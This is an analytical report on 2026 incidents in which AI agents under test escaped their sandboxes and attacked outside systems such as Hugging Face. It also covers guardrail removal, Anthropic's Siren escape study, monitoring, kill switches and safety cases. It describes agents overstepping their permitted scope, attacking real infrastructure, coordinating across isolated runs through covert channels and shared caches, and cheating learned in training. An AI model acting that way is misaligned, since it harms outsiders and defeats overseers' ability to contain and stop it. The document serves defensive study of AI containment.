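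AISI's test compares models without relying on replays. All seven models had the same open internet connection. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused what earlier ones had left. Even so, the difference is hard to explain by the environment alone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, attributes the behaviour mainly to the models and calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

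Anthropic found similar differences between models in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

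The claim that misconfiguration explains everything can be checked by asking what would have prevented each case.

| Case | Would the boundary the operators intended have prevented it? | Would a more cautious agent have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | Yes | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, if Frontier meant to block GitHub | Yes |
| OpenAI's model posting to GitHub | No, the boundary had a flaw | Yes |
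| Pillar's demonstrations | No, the design had the weakness | Not if an attacker misled the agent |
| AISI's test | No, AISI meant to leave the internet open | Yes |

The claim fits only the first two rows, and only partly. The open connection made the attacks possible, but the model also had to look for a target outside the exercise and ignore signs that the target was real. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. AISI deliberately allowed the open connection in its test. It concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

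The case of the early version of Opus 4.6 is the closest to a failure of the environment alone. The model recognised that it could not finish the task and tried to stop, but a broken command kept it running until it had used up its token budget. Yet it too went on to attack machines that it had briefly suspected belonged to strangers, without asking whether it was allowed to.

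## What changes when a model's safety guardrails are switched off?

OpenAI's agents, the Claude models in Irregular's tests and the agents in AISI's test all ran with some of their safety guardrails switched off. Guardrails are measures that stop a model from doing harmful things. A tester can remove one kind and keep the others, so "disabled" can mean several things, and which guardrails are removed affects how much the tester relies on the sandbox to prevent harm.

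### Four kinds of guardrail

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help breaking into a stranger's server. These refusals are part of the model itself, so no setting switches them off, although a developer can test a version that has had less of this training.

A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI uses classifiers to keep dangerous hacking tasks from reaching its models.

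A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before the user's request. OpenAI's Codex has a system prompt that encourages the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, but the prompt works only if the model follows it.

Features that review an agent's actions, such as Codex's auto-review or Claude Code's auto mode, can stop a step the agent has already decided to take.

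Suppose the web shop's agent can't get a package it needs to fix the checkout bug and starts attacking the package mirror. The programmer's request was harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse it, and a classifier that reads only requests would have allowed it. The system prompt might have discouraged the attack, and a reviewer might have blocked the command.

### What was missing in July 2026

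According to OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had none of the cyber classifiers or auto-review that OpenAI's products use. Instead of the products' system prompts, they had a lighter, generic one that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

OpenAI doesn't report removing trained refusals from either of the two models. But it acknowledges that it often does research without the safety training it gives models for outside use, so the research model may have had less of that training. OpenAI says only that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without classifiers and "with reduced safeguards".

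Anthropic describes a narrower change in Irregular's tests, where the models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's test also ran without these safeguards, and its agents had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says AISI routinely gave agents this access in its cyber tests at the time, but no longer does.

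### Why testers remove guardrails

A model that refuses to hack gets a low score on a hacking test, no matter how skilled it is. GPT-5.2's reluctance to attempt an escape probably lowered its score on SandboxEscapeBench.

Classifiers can hide a model's ability even more thoroughly. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect a hacking task, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5, tested without such classifiers, scores far higher on skills like exploit development. Cyber tests run only on Fable 5 with its classifiers on would mostly measure the ability of Opus 4.8.

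OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If it tested only the guarded version, it would have to assume that the guardrails work when deciding how strong they should be. Attackers may find a way around them, so the developer needs to know what the model can do without them.

Measuring an agent's hacking skill is a good reason to remove some guardrails, but OpenAI removed more than that justifies. A tester has to remove whatever stops the agent from attacking its assigned target, but can still tell the agent to leave everything else alone and keep a reviewer that blocks attacks on the package mirror. An agent under those limits can still show how well it exploits the flaw it has been given.

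| Guardrail | In OpenAI's July tests | Would keeping it hide hacking skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | OpenAI doesn't report removing them, but the research model may have had less safety training | Yes, if the model refuses the task |
| Classifiers against hacking | Off | Yes |
| System prompt | Generic version instead of the product's | Probably not much, if it permits attacks on the assigned target |
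| Review of actions | Off | Probably not much, if the reviewer knows what the target is |

The last two answers are less certain. A strict system prompt might make an agent too cautious even against its intended target, and a reviewer would make mistakes. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing ExploitGym scores with and without its production system prompt.

### How the risk moves to the sandbox

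In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

When guardrails are switched off, more agents try to get out, and the sandbox has to stop all of them. Suppose 10,000 agents take a hacking test without guardrails, one in ten tries to get out, and the sandbox fails against one attempt in a hundred. On average, ten agents escape. With the same sandbox, guardrails that cut the number of attempts by a factor of 100 would lower the average to 0.1 escapes per test, or about one escape in every ten tests of that size.

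This calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and in July they were not. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and techniques on their message board, so one agent's success made the next attempt easier. Guardrails that discouraged the early attempts might have prevented many later ones too. But a single agent that got through could still have shared its method with the rest.

### What happened when OpenAI put the guardrails back

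After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Replacing the lightweight system prompt OpenAI uses for research models with the system prompt and harness from one of its products could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its previous level.

That supports the argument that guardrails had been holding back a large share of the risk. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the rates behind the comparison. A fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but they would leave very different levels of risk in the next test. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested, and it had shut down the research model on 25 July. "Can drop" may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

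OpenAI's technical report also attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the Codex harness in another. OpenAI may have tested both, or one passage may be wrong. Either way, the harness and the system prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

Even a true hundredfold drop would not have made the July test safe. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold drop would have left about seven. Those seven might have achieved little without others to work with, but a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that the rest used.

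OpenAI also ran auto-review on some of the agents' records from the incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging, because a single early flag would be enough if the harness then ended the run. But an agent blocked in a live test can try another route, and replaying old records can't show what it would have tried.

It is also unclear how closely the replay matched the product, where auto-review checks only actions that need extra permission. The agents began by misusing a mirror they already had permission to use, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the product's reviewer would have seen those requests.

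According to OpenAI, the classifiers would also have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is less informative, because the test consists of hacking. With those classifiers on, the test could not have run, so the agents could not have escaped from it.

All these results come from the company that ran the failed test, which also sells the products whose guardrails did well. METR didn't check the results. The direction of the effect is believable, but someone else needs to reproduce the hundredfold figure and report the underlying rates.

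### Anthropic's Siren study

Anthropic published a more detailed comparison in November 2026. O'Rahilly and Kaviani built Siren to find out what models do when a sandbox has a hole, and why. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside each sandbox that would help the models finish.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of six models without the safeguards that Anthropic's products have. Each model faced the same scenarios, more than 1,700 in all. The sandboxes came in 26 versions, including containers and virtual machines. The tasks were ordinary software development or operations work, and the bait was a credential, a file or a service that resembled the internet. Some prompts added pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but none told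 the model that it could leave the sandbox.

Anthropic also ran the weakened sandboxes inside a hardened outer one, so a model that got out of a weakened sandbox was still contained (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). OpenAI's July tests could have used the same precaution.

The study separates three kinds of behavior: reaching outside the sandbox or trying to, using what was found there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Anthropic calls the third misaligned use. The distinction matters because looking through a gap in the sandbox and then reporting it is very different from taking a password.

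The newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use was much rarer in these models, at 0.6% to 1.6%, according to *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026). The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, the model that had caused most of the trouble in AISI's test.

Anthropic got a similar result from a separate set of more than 1,800 escape scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

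The researchers then changed the instructions and tools to see what would keep the models inside the sandbox. The simplest change was to tell the model what kind of sandbox it was in and give it six rules, including one to stop and say so when the task needed something it hadn't been given. This made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox, depending on the model. The rate at which the newest models reached outside fell to about 2% or less.

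| Change | How often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that gives the model broad authority over its machine or tells it to search thoroughly | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Describe the sandbox and state six rules | Fell by 68% to 96% of the original rate |
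| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

With the last combination, misaligned use disappeared in five of the six models and fell to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Deadlines had a surprisingly small effect, given that pressure is an obvious explanation for an agent cutting corners. Wording that seemed to give permission mattered much more. Prompts for hacking tests are full of such wording, including instructions to attack things and often to keep trying. If Siren's result carries over to hacking tests, the lack of limits in Irregular's prompts, which Anthropic acknowledged in July, made the models more likely to go too far, apart from any effect of the missing classifiers.

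*AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in replays of recorded runs, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched restricted material in 96% to 100% of misaligned-use cases. This is higher than Anthropic's estimate of 83% for overeager actions in general, possibly because Anthropic used Siren both to tune and to test auto mode, and a system tends to do well on scenarios it was tuned on.

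Siren is better evidence than OpenAI's comparison because Anthropic reports rates and ran six models on identical scenarios, but it is still a developer's study of its own models. Anthropic warns that the rates don't predict how often escapes happen in real use. It doesn't fully know why the newer models improved, but suspects that training them to respect boundaries helped. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post on the study, relays the further caution that newer models may behave better partly because they identify the scenarios as likely tests. If so, the improvement would be smaller in ordinary work.

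Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support that, because every sandbox in it had a hole and it never compared a sound sandbox with a set of rules. Anthropic itself says that these measures don't replace setting up a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws. Siren's tasks were also routine. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's attack suggest that once an agent is heading towards harm, a rule loses much of its effect within a few turns, and OpenAI's agents had days to act.

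### Cheating is not the same as misuse

A serious objection to blaming the missing guardrails for the July attack is that many guardrails exist to stop people from using a model to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to harm Hugging Face. Anthropic makes the same distinction between user misuse, in which a person tells the agent to do something harmful, and model misbehavior, in which the agent does harm that no one asked for.

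The events of May are the best evidence for the objection. The agent that first attacked OpenAI's package mirror was only trying to fill in a spreadsheet. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests would not have flagged that task, and the model had no reason to refuse it.

A classifier that reads the agent's commands might have detected the attack, since the attack would look the same whatever the agent's motive. Any hacking would be suspicious in a spreadsheet task, but ExploitGym requires the agent to hack. A classifier that only recognises hacking can't distinguish the assigned work from an attack on the mirror, so the tester has to switch it off to run the test.

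So the objection is right about refusals and misuse classifiers. It is weaker against system prompts and action review, which can limit an agent doing legitimate work. OpenAI's report treats these two separately, as ways to reduce misalignment. They were also missing in July, and OpenAI credits them with the hundredfold drop and the flagged actions in its later experiments.

None of these measures removes an agent's tendency to cheat, and training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating. A system prompt can suppress the tendency, but it remains and can resurface if the agent ignores the prompt or loses track of it after several days.

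Better training may make more difference than guardrails added afterwards. In Siren, neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.2 had its product safeguards, yet misaligned use was at least 16 times as common in the older model. Switching off the guardrails is much less risky with a well-trained model than with one that has learned to cheat, but the tester may not know before the test which kind of model it is. OpenAI did not discover much of what its research model had learned until it reviewed the training records after the attack.

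### When guardrails stop the defenders

Guardrails can also block legitimate security work when they are on, as Hugging Face found while investigating the attack. Its disclosure says staff wanted AI agents to analyse the log of the attacker's actions, and first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The company complained that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

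Hugging Face doesn't name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on those computers, the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, never left Hugging Face. The company noticed this benefit only after the switch.

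Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used the Chinese model both to detect the attack and to understand its scope. The disclosure doesn't support the claim about detection, because it mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis and doesn't name the language model in the monitoring system.

Hugging Face remarked at the time that its own staff were blocked while the attacker was bound by no usage policy. It did not yet know that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the attacking agents' classifiers.

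Hugging Face explicitly rejects the conclusion that guardrails do more harm than good in security work, and says it has shared its experience with the providers. It advises other defenders to choose and vet, before an incident happens, a capable model that they can run themselves.

A classifier processes the text of a request without access to its purpose, and an attack log contains the same commands whether a defender is studying it or a criminal is copying it. Making a model stricter therefore tends to block more defenders as well as more criminals. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also wrongly refuses more harmless ones. Developers can give known security teams a less restricted version, as OpenAI does with Astra, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

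A defender who switches to a less restricted model also becomes responsible for more of the containment. The attacker's log may contain a prompt injection. Hugging Face kept the analysis on its own infrastructure, which protected the data from outsiders, but an analysis agent with access to live systems would still need its own sandbox.

### What a test should require in exchange

Testers will keep removing guardrails, but they should remove only those that would hide the ability they want to measure, and they should have to replace each one they remove.

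OpenAI says it will bring its models back into use one workload at a time, with environment and network restrictions as well as prompt, monitoring and review guardrails. This is a sensible change, and it suggests that at least some of those guardrails could have been on in July.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that Anthropic had stopped cyber tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its testing systems. Anthropic announced new rules on 31 August, according to Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs, Then Wrote Rules for Everyone*. The most useful addition is a different kind of classifier. It looks for attempts to escape the sandbox, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

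Such a classifier can stay on during a hacking test because it doesn't block hacking as such. It will sometimes end a valid run by mistake, but the tester loses only some computing time. In a test of escape itself, like SandboxEscapeBench, the classifier would have to allow escapes from the inner sandbox and stop attempts to escape an outer one. Siren's hardened outer sandbox shows that testers can work this way.

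The new rules also apply before a run starts. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* lists sandboxes with no internet connection, explicit instructions about what the agent can attack, and checks for ways out. Checking for ways out would probably have found the open connection in Irregular's tests. The check should use a model at least as capable as the one being tested, also without its guardrails, because a weaker or more reluctant model may miss a way out that the tested model will find.

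The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. Siren's reporting tool reduced how often models reached outside, and in Anthropic's replays, an internal research model took a penalty-free exit when it had one. In ExploitGym, where many tasks may be impossible, an agent should be able to report that its task can't be done, and the report shouldn't count as a failure. Testers might lose some information about how persistent a model can be, but they could study that separately in a sandbox with no network access.

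Someone also has to monitor the test while it runs. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told CPO Magazine that developers should be able to detect escape attempts in real time. He called it "negligent" that Anthropic did not find its incidents until after OpenAI's announcement, though a court might not agree.

In OpenAI's case, staff traced the alert of 27 June to ExploitGym but let the run continue, so detection alone would not have been enough. In a test without guardrails, such an alert should stop the run automatically, and restarting it should require approval from someone who knows which guardrails are off.

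## What would it take for a sandbox to hold?

Guardrails reduce the number of agents that try to get out, but the sandbox has to stop the rest. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks whether sandboxes can do that. He says he tries hard not to work on AI and describes the essay as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

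### Careless operators or a hopeless task?

One reading of the July 2026 incident is that OpenAI had a sound sandbox but ran it badly. According to The Stack, OpenAI's early disclosures suggested that the sandboxes' design was not the problem, because the agents got out through a flaw in a package mirror that the company had deliberately let them use. Green's history of the incident also includes avoidable mistakes. He criticises OpenAI for doing nothing when a team saw an agent using the message board in May, and for rebuilding the mirror in July without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel.

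An agent can attack anything it can reach, so the mirror was part of the boundary whether or not OpenAI counted it as part of the sandbox. Two agents also escaped their containers and took over the surrounding virtual machines.

A more pessimistic reading is that ordinary isolation software has too many weak points to hold a capable agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who had suspected that a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber would get out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester says that how often the model escaped, and how, "removed all doubt", and blames the amount of software that an agent can attack, which grows with even harmless features such as a display. Schneier's verdict on using a virtual machine to contain an agent is "It won't work." That may be too sweeping, because a micro VM has far fewer features to attack than an ordinary virtual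 machine.

Green's own warning would apply even if the isolation software had no flaws. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green compares the July incident to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green asks readers to imagine people's personal agents in place of the test runs, and email, Slack or WhatsApp in place of the cache. A message that takes over one agent could then make that agent send it to others.

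The July records show that messages could override an agent's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that holds back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it thinks it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posts "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treats this as authorisation and continues. OpenAI has also found that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although Green says nobody has yet seen one spreading in the wild. Personal agents working for different people might be harder to recruit, since the July agents had similar tasks and good reasons to cooperate.

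OpenAI is responding partly by training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This is alignment rather than containment, so it supports Green's doubts about relying on sandboxes alone. A test agent can work without a shared cache, but a personal agent is of little use if it can't read messages.

### How small risks add up

Even a very good sandbox can fail if enough agents try to leave it. If each of *n* independent runs has a chance *p* of escaping, the chance that none escapes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

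Suppose, as an illustration, that each run has a 0.1% chance of escape. A tester who watched a hundred runs would probably see no escapes and might conclude that the sandbox was secure. But in 1,200 runs, roughly the number of agents that used the main message board in July, the chance of at least one escape is about 70%. To bring the chance of any escape below 1%, the chance per run would have to fall to about one in 120,000. For 10,000 runs, it would have to be about one in a million.

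No single layer is likely to be that reliable, so engineers stack several. If three independent layers each fail once in 100 runs, all three fail together once in a million runs (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). The chance of an escape in 1,200 runs would be about 0.12%.

This multiplication works only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose one administrator's password can turn off all three layers, and agents find it once in 100 runs. The chance of escape is then back to about one in 100 per run, as if there were only one layer. Even if agents find the password only once in 10,000 runs, that is still a hundred times as likely as all three layers failing separately. A fourth layer controlled by the same password would barely help, and the money would be better spent on getting rid of the password.

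OpenAI's package mirror was a shared weakness of this kind, because an agent that took it over no longer had to defeat the network controls.

### When agents share what they find

Agents that share discoveries break the independence assumption in another way. An agent working alone has to find a way through all three layers itself, but a group that shares needs to find a way through each layer only once, and a different agent can do it each time. After one agent gets past the first layer, it can tell the others how, and they can all start on the second.

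| Illustrative sandbox | Chance that a given run escapes | Chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer that fails once in 1,000 runs | 0.1% | About 70% |
| Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 runs | 0.0001% | About 0.12% |
| The same layers, plus a shared weakness that agents find once in 100 runs | About 1% | More than 99.99% |
| Three independent layers, with agents that share every discovery | Depends on the other agents | More than 99.99% |

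The last row assumes that runs last long enough for agents to use each other's discoveries and that a method that works in one run will work in the others. Real agents share discoveries less perfectly than this. OpenAI's agents sometimes got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Still, OpenAI says the message board let them pool work and computing power across evaluations that were supposed to be separate.

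Identical runs can also fail together without communicating. When every run uses the same model and the same faulty sandbox, many agents may escape if the model can find the flaw, and none will if it can't. The formula can then overstate the chance of at least one escape, and it doesn't show that hundreds of agents might escape at once.

Whoever runs the tests therefore has to separate the agents from each other as well as from the internet. Giving each run its own credential and its own copy of every service would help. Running fewer agents at once would also help, but testing would take longer.

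### OpenAI's rebuilt sandboxes

On 20 July, OpenAI required the research workloads that had used containers to run in micro VMs, and at first it blocked all their outgoing network traffic. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or computer, including by finding a flaw nobody knew about.

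High-risk workloads now have two network controls, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster of servers. An agent that defeats the first should still face the second. How independent the two controls are depends on details such as whether one administrator account can change both. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

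OpenAI isolates each service that the agents still need, or restricts or replaces it. This is probably the most important change, because it directly addresses the weakness that the agents exploited.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a system in which a single compromise doesn't open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. Meeting that standard would have closed the July route, where control of one server was enough. But the agents were also good at combining flaws, so a sandbox that withstands one compromise may still fail after a second. Agents this persistent could make the second attempt within hours.

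OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack these boundaries continuously. It points out that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. A sandbox that passed its tests may therefore be insecure a month later.

### Alarms and the people who answer them

A sandbox only has to hold until someone stops the agent. In July the agents had days to get through. OpenAI already monitored many models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down before acting, but those monitors didn't run on the ExploitGym tests. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier."

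In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they pick up something suspicious, automated investigators that use more compute examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

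That reverses the approach of 27 June, when responders let the run continue. Under the new rule, anyone who wants to keep an experiment running has to show it is safe. Two half-hours could still add up to an hour, and in July the message board had almost 1,200 posts three hours after it started. But the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's servers, so a pause after an hour would have prevented much of the damage.

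OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it adapted those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the same attack is an easier test than detecting a new kind.

Following the rule will also take a lot of computing power and staff time. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If OpenAI launches 20,000 runs and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm (another illustrative figure), staff have to handle 20 false alarms as emergencies. They may be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly or make the detectors less sensitive. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically, without waiting for anyone to respond.

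The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that monitoring is also becoming less reliable as models improve. That makes simpler alarms more valuable. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate task would use, so an agent that tries it sets off the alarm whatever appears in its reasoning.

### Stopping a run in 35 seconds

Responders also need a way to stop a run once they decide to. On 19 July, they began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the first alert. In November, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

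凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how. When the monitors decide that a job should stop, they send its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary record of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

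If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", meaning it refuses requests until the service returns. An agent that crashed Control Room to avoid being stopped would therefore have its own requests refused. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, so an accidental fault can also halt legitimate research across the company, which is presumably why OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail.

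Halting the model leaves its earlier work in place. In July, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts, and in May others set up a relay on Hugging Face. A script that an agent had started on someone else's server would keep running after the model stopped. The halt also can't help until someone or something detects a problem, which in most cases will take much longer than the 35 seconds.

### Two pauses and an offline internet

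OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to test results on 7 August. After those results, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability the company classes as "critical". During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and ran its own attacks on them. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the pause ended.

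About a month after that announcement, another agent got out of its sandbox. On 20 September, a research model in training contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the configuration of DNS, the system that finds the network address for a name. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

This escape was far smaller than July's, and OpenAI responded much faster. But it happened after the company had announced tighter network controls, and it started with a basic network service that is easy to overlook. If a system lets any traffic through, its operators must find every such gap before the agents do.

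On 23 October, OpenAI ended live internet access in frontier training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement an "offline world". The company copied and indexed a large collection of web pages, and models in training can search and read the copies but can't contact the real sites. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

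OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new environment. The models combined flaws to escape hardened virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them, and they found new paths to the internet. Finding these holes in a planned exercise is much better than finding them during a real run. But the exercise also supports the pessimistic view of virtual machines, because these had already been hardened.

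The attacking agents also communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI, they sent signals through changes in the speed of shared hardware, the kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973. When OpenAI started monitoring that channel, the agents used shared storage instead. So agents can still communicate with each other without internet access. Giving every agent its own physical machine would remove many of these channels, but would be very expensive with tens of thousands of agents.

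### What would full disconnection cost?

Every outsider harmed by a test in the summer of 2026 was reachable over the internet. An agent with no outside connection, direct or through another service, can't break into a stranger's server however many times it tries. This holds even if operators misjudge how capable or well behaved the model is, whereas relying on guardrails requires them to know both.

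A hacking test like ExploitGym should work nearly as well when fully disconnected, because the target program runs inside the test environment and testers can install the necessary packages beforehand. The test might be less realistic, since a human attacker can look things up online, and an agent without a particular tool might get a lower score. Testers could reduce these problems by supplying a wider set of tools and a copy of the relevant documentation.

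Cutting off live internet access makes training harder, because a model that will later do research or use websites for customers has to practise those skills. Saved pages are good enough for reading, but not for logging in, filling out forms or dealing with a site that changes as the agent works. Developers can build imitation websites for this, though each one takes work and will differ from the real thing. The model may then first use the live internet when staff try it or after release, when it has more guardrails but can also affect real people.

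Disconnection can also make tasks impossible, as happened with the spreadsheet task that led an agent to attack the package mirror in May. If a developer cuts the connection but leaves thousands of such tasks in the training data, each one gives its models a reason to attack the sandbox, and training may reward those that succeed. OpenAI admits that training on this scale makes it hard to ensure that every task is solvable as intended, so it is expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Without such graders, disconnection might make the remaining boundary harder to defend.

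Isolation limits an agent's usefulness most after release. The web shop could keep its coding agent offline for most repairs to the checkout page, but an agent that answers customers' emails or orders stock needs a connection. Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once required a person or a whole team, the benefits lost by not deploying them become large enough to favour adoption, as long as companies can make the products safe. This is a reasonable argument for useful products with limited access, but a weaker one for broad access, because the company using the agent gets the benefit while strangers may suffer part of the damage.

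Even an offline agent has to deliver its work. Someone copies the checkout fix out of the sandbox and runs it, and researchers at Pillar Security found that a trusted program may act on the agent's files before anyone has read them. Taking the agent completely offline removes the largest risk to outsiders, but someone still has to check its output.

The best rule is probably to disconnect dangerous tests and frontier training by default and require a specific reason for each exception. OpenAI has moved in this direction by allowing research workloads to fetch live pages only case by case. For deployed agents, a short list of necessary destinations is more realistic, though an agent can misuse any of them.

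### What a safety case would have to prove

Someone still has to decide when a sandbox is good enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power make similar decisions using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

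OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases at that point. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, outlines sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers use it. A safety case would have to show that these safeguards are good enough.

Testing alone couldn't supply the evidence. Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of escape is below one in 120,000 per run, the illustrative figure that keeps the risk over 1,200 runs under 1%. If a test produces no escapes in *n* runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so the test would need about 360,000 runs without an escape. Some of OpenAI's runs lasted for days. The result would also apply only to that model in that sandbox, so a more capable model or a change to the network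 would mean starting again.

A convincing case would have to rely more on how the sandbox is built. It would list every service an agent can reach, directly or indirectly, along with what would happen if the agent took it over. It would show that no single password, program or administrator can defeat several layers, and that agents in different runs can't share what they learn. It would also give measured times for detecting an escape and stopping the run, from exercises in which the responders didn't know what was coming.

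The weakest part of such a case would be the claim that nobody has missed a way out. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July and believed it worked. Attacks by the strongest available model can make the claim more credible, but a model still in training may be better at escaping than any model that has tested the sandbox.

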